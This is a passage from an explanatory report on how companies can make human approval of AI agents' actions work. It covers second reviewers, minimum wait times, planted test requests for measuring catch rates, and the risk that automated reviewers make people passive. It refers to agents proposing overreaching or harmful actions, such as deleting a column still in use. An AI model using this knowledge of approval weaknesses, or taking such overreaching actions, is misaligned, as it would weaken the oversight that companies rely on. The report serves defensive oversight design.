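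In these tests the effects report went to a language model, but a human approver could use one too. Ben's company could run the migration script on a copy of the database and then run every program that uses the table. Ben would see the billing job fail during the test instead of the following January. This requires a realistic copy, and someone has to remember to include the yearly job. It doesn't work for actions that nobody can rehearse, such as an email to a customer. Caper cuts off outbound network access because it can't undo effects outside the container.

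### Required reasons, waiting times and second readers

Companies also try to make approvers slow down or share the work. They might require a written reason, keep the "approve" button inactive for a minimum time, or add a second independent reader. There is no known test of any of these measures with agents' requests, though one may exist, so the case for them rests on general reasoning and related experiments.

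Requiring a reason makes approvers put their judgment into words, but they can easily type "looks fine" 200 times. Asking for a fact they have to look up is more useful. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who oversaw an agent's work. They ran tests and inspected the results but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on the tasks where they missed defects as on the others. A form that asks Ben which programs have read the column in the past 13 months directs him to the right evidence. However, the form's designer has to know which question to ask, and a question that suits column deletions won't suit payments.

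A minimum reading time would prevent two-second approvals, but it can't make anyone read. Ben could open the request, answer an email and come back when the button becomes active. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers generally caught a larger share of unsafe requests with screens that took longer, but those screens also contained more information. The consequence screen took less time than the log, and volunteers refused at least as many unsafe requests with it, so time alone doesn't explain the improvement. A 30-second wait would also add 100 minutes over 200 prompts, most of it on harmless requests. A delay makes more sense for a few irreversible actions.

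The benefit of a second reader depends on whether the two people make different mistakes. If Ben and Carla each catch 60% of harmful requests, their misses are unrelated and either can refuse, they catch 84% between them:

- both miss: 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16
- at least one catches: 1 − 0.16 = 0.84

If two approvers each catch only 15% of harmful requests and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch about 28%. If they always miss the same requests, the second approver adds nothing. A second approver can also increase wrong refusals. If each refuses 10% of harmless requests and their mistakes are unrelated, together they refuse 19%.

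Carla shouldn't see Ben's decision before she makes her own, and she could start from different evidence, so that their mistakes are as independent as possible. Ben might read the migration script while Carla checks which programs use the table. Reviewing each request twice doubles the work, and either reviewer may take less care because the other is also checking.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted requests

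To find out whether any of these measures helps, a company has to know how many harmful requests its approvers received, so it can plant test requests itself. These look real and ask for something the approver should refuse, but approving them does nothing. Many companies test their staff with fake phishing emails in the same way, and Anthropic used this method when it replaced one prompt per tester with a dangerous command.

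Suppose Ben's company plants 40 such requests over several months and its approvers refuse 6. The catch rate is 6 / 40 = 15%. Forty requests are a small sample, so the true rate may differ a good deal. One standard way to calculate a 95% interval is the Wilson method, where p is the measured rate, n is the number of requests and z is 1.96:

- centre = (p + z² / 2n) / (1 + z² / n) = 0.181
- margin = z × √(p(1 − p) / n + z² / 4n²) / (1 + z² / n) = 0.110
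- interval = 0.181 ± 0.110, or about 7% to 29%

Even at the upper end of the interval, approvers miss about seven in ten harmful requests, so the company has good reason to act. But the sample is too small to detect a moderate improvement. If the company introduces a new display and approvers then refuse 12 of 40 planted requests, the measured rate has doubled to 30%, but the difference could still be due to chance. With 160 requests in each period and the same two rates, chance would be an unlikely explanation. These calculations assume that the decisions are independent, so the result is less certain if a few approvers each answer many requests.

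The results also depend on which harmful requests the company plants. The approver must be able to recognise the harm from the screen or from records they can reach, or the test will measure missing information rather than attention. Some requests should be subtle, such as one that names the archive table instead of the live one. If they are all as obvious as a command to erase the whole disk, the catch rate will look better than it is.

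People may disagree about what an approver should refuse. Turan had a language model label 125 actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. Agreement between the three was moderate (0.52, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). A planted request should therefore break a written rule, so that approving it is clearly a mistake.

If the company plants too many bad requests, approvers will learn to expect them, as participants probably did in experiments where every second or third request was bad. But with too few, it will take years to get a usable estimate of how many approvers catch. Pooling results across approvers shortens the wait, but two or three planted requests per person are too few to judge any individual. The company should also track how many harmless requests approvers refuse.

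A planted request must never become a real action. In Schrock's format, the company could address it to a test service, so that the real deletion service would refuse the approval. The company should keep the list of planted requests where the agent and the approvers can't read it. Once the test is over, it should mark the records as a test, because otherwise an auditor may find Ben's signature on a deletion that nobody proposed. Approvers should know that tests take place, and learn the result soon after each one.

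### The risk that an automated reviewer makes people passive

A person who knows that a program has already checked a request may check it less carefully. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers who rely too much on automated results stop maintaining their own understanding of the task and may eventually lose the skills they need to oversee it.

Approvers who receive fewer requests also see less of what the agent is doing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an approver has to keep track of the agent's goals, plan, current state and earlier actions. Someone who answers four requests a day hasn't followed the work in between, so the approval screen has to provide this information.

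Yan's experiment offers a little evidence on whether people become passive. Participants who saw only the requests a model referred to them approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among those who decided on every request. The difference is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way, so it may be due to chance. In addition, 70% of the referred requests were bad, so people had little opportunity to get used to harmless ones.

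Even if the automated reviewer makes Ben passive, the two together may catch more than he would alone. Suppose the reviewer catches 83% of harmful requests, as Anthropic's early version did with real overreaching actions. Ben then checks every request it passes, but catches only 15% of the harmful ones because he trusts the reviewer. If their misses are unrelated, 0.17 × 0.85 = 14% of harmful requests get through and the pair catches 86%. Adding the reviewer is a clear improvement if Ben would catch 60% on his own, but it makes the company less safe if he would catch 95%.

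The objection therefore matters most for the careful specialist who receives a few important requests about a system they know well. For these requests, a company can require Ben's approval whatever the automated reviewer decides, and hide the reviewer's verdict until he has decided. It can still show him what the reviewer could not establish, for example that it found no record of which programs read the column. Hossain and colleagues similarly suggest sending people the cases where the monitor lacks evidence, and stating on the screen what is missing.

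A company can test for passivity by turning the automated reviewer on or off at random each week and comparing the share of planted harmful requests that Ben catches with and without it. In both cases, the planted requests should be ones the reviewer is known to miss, because those would still reach Ben when it is on.
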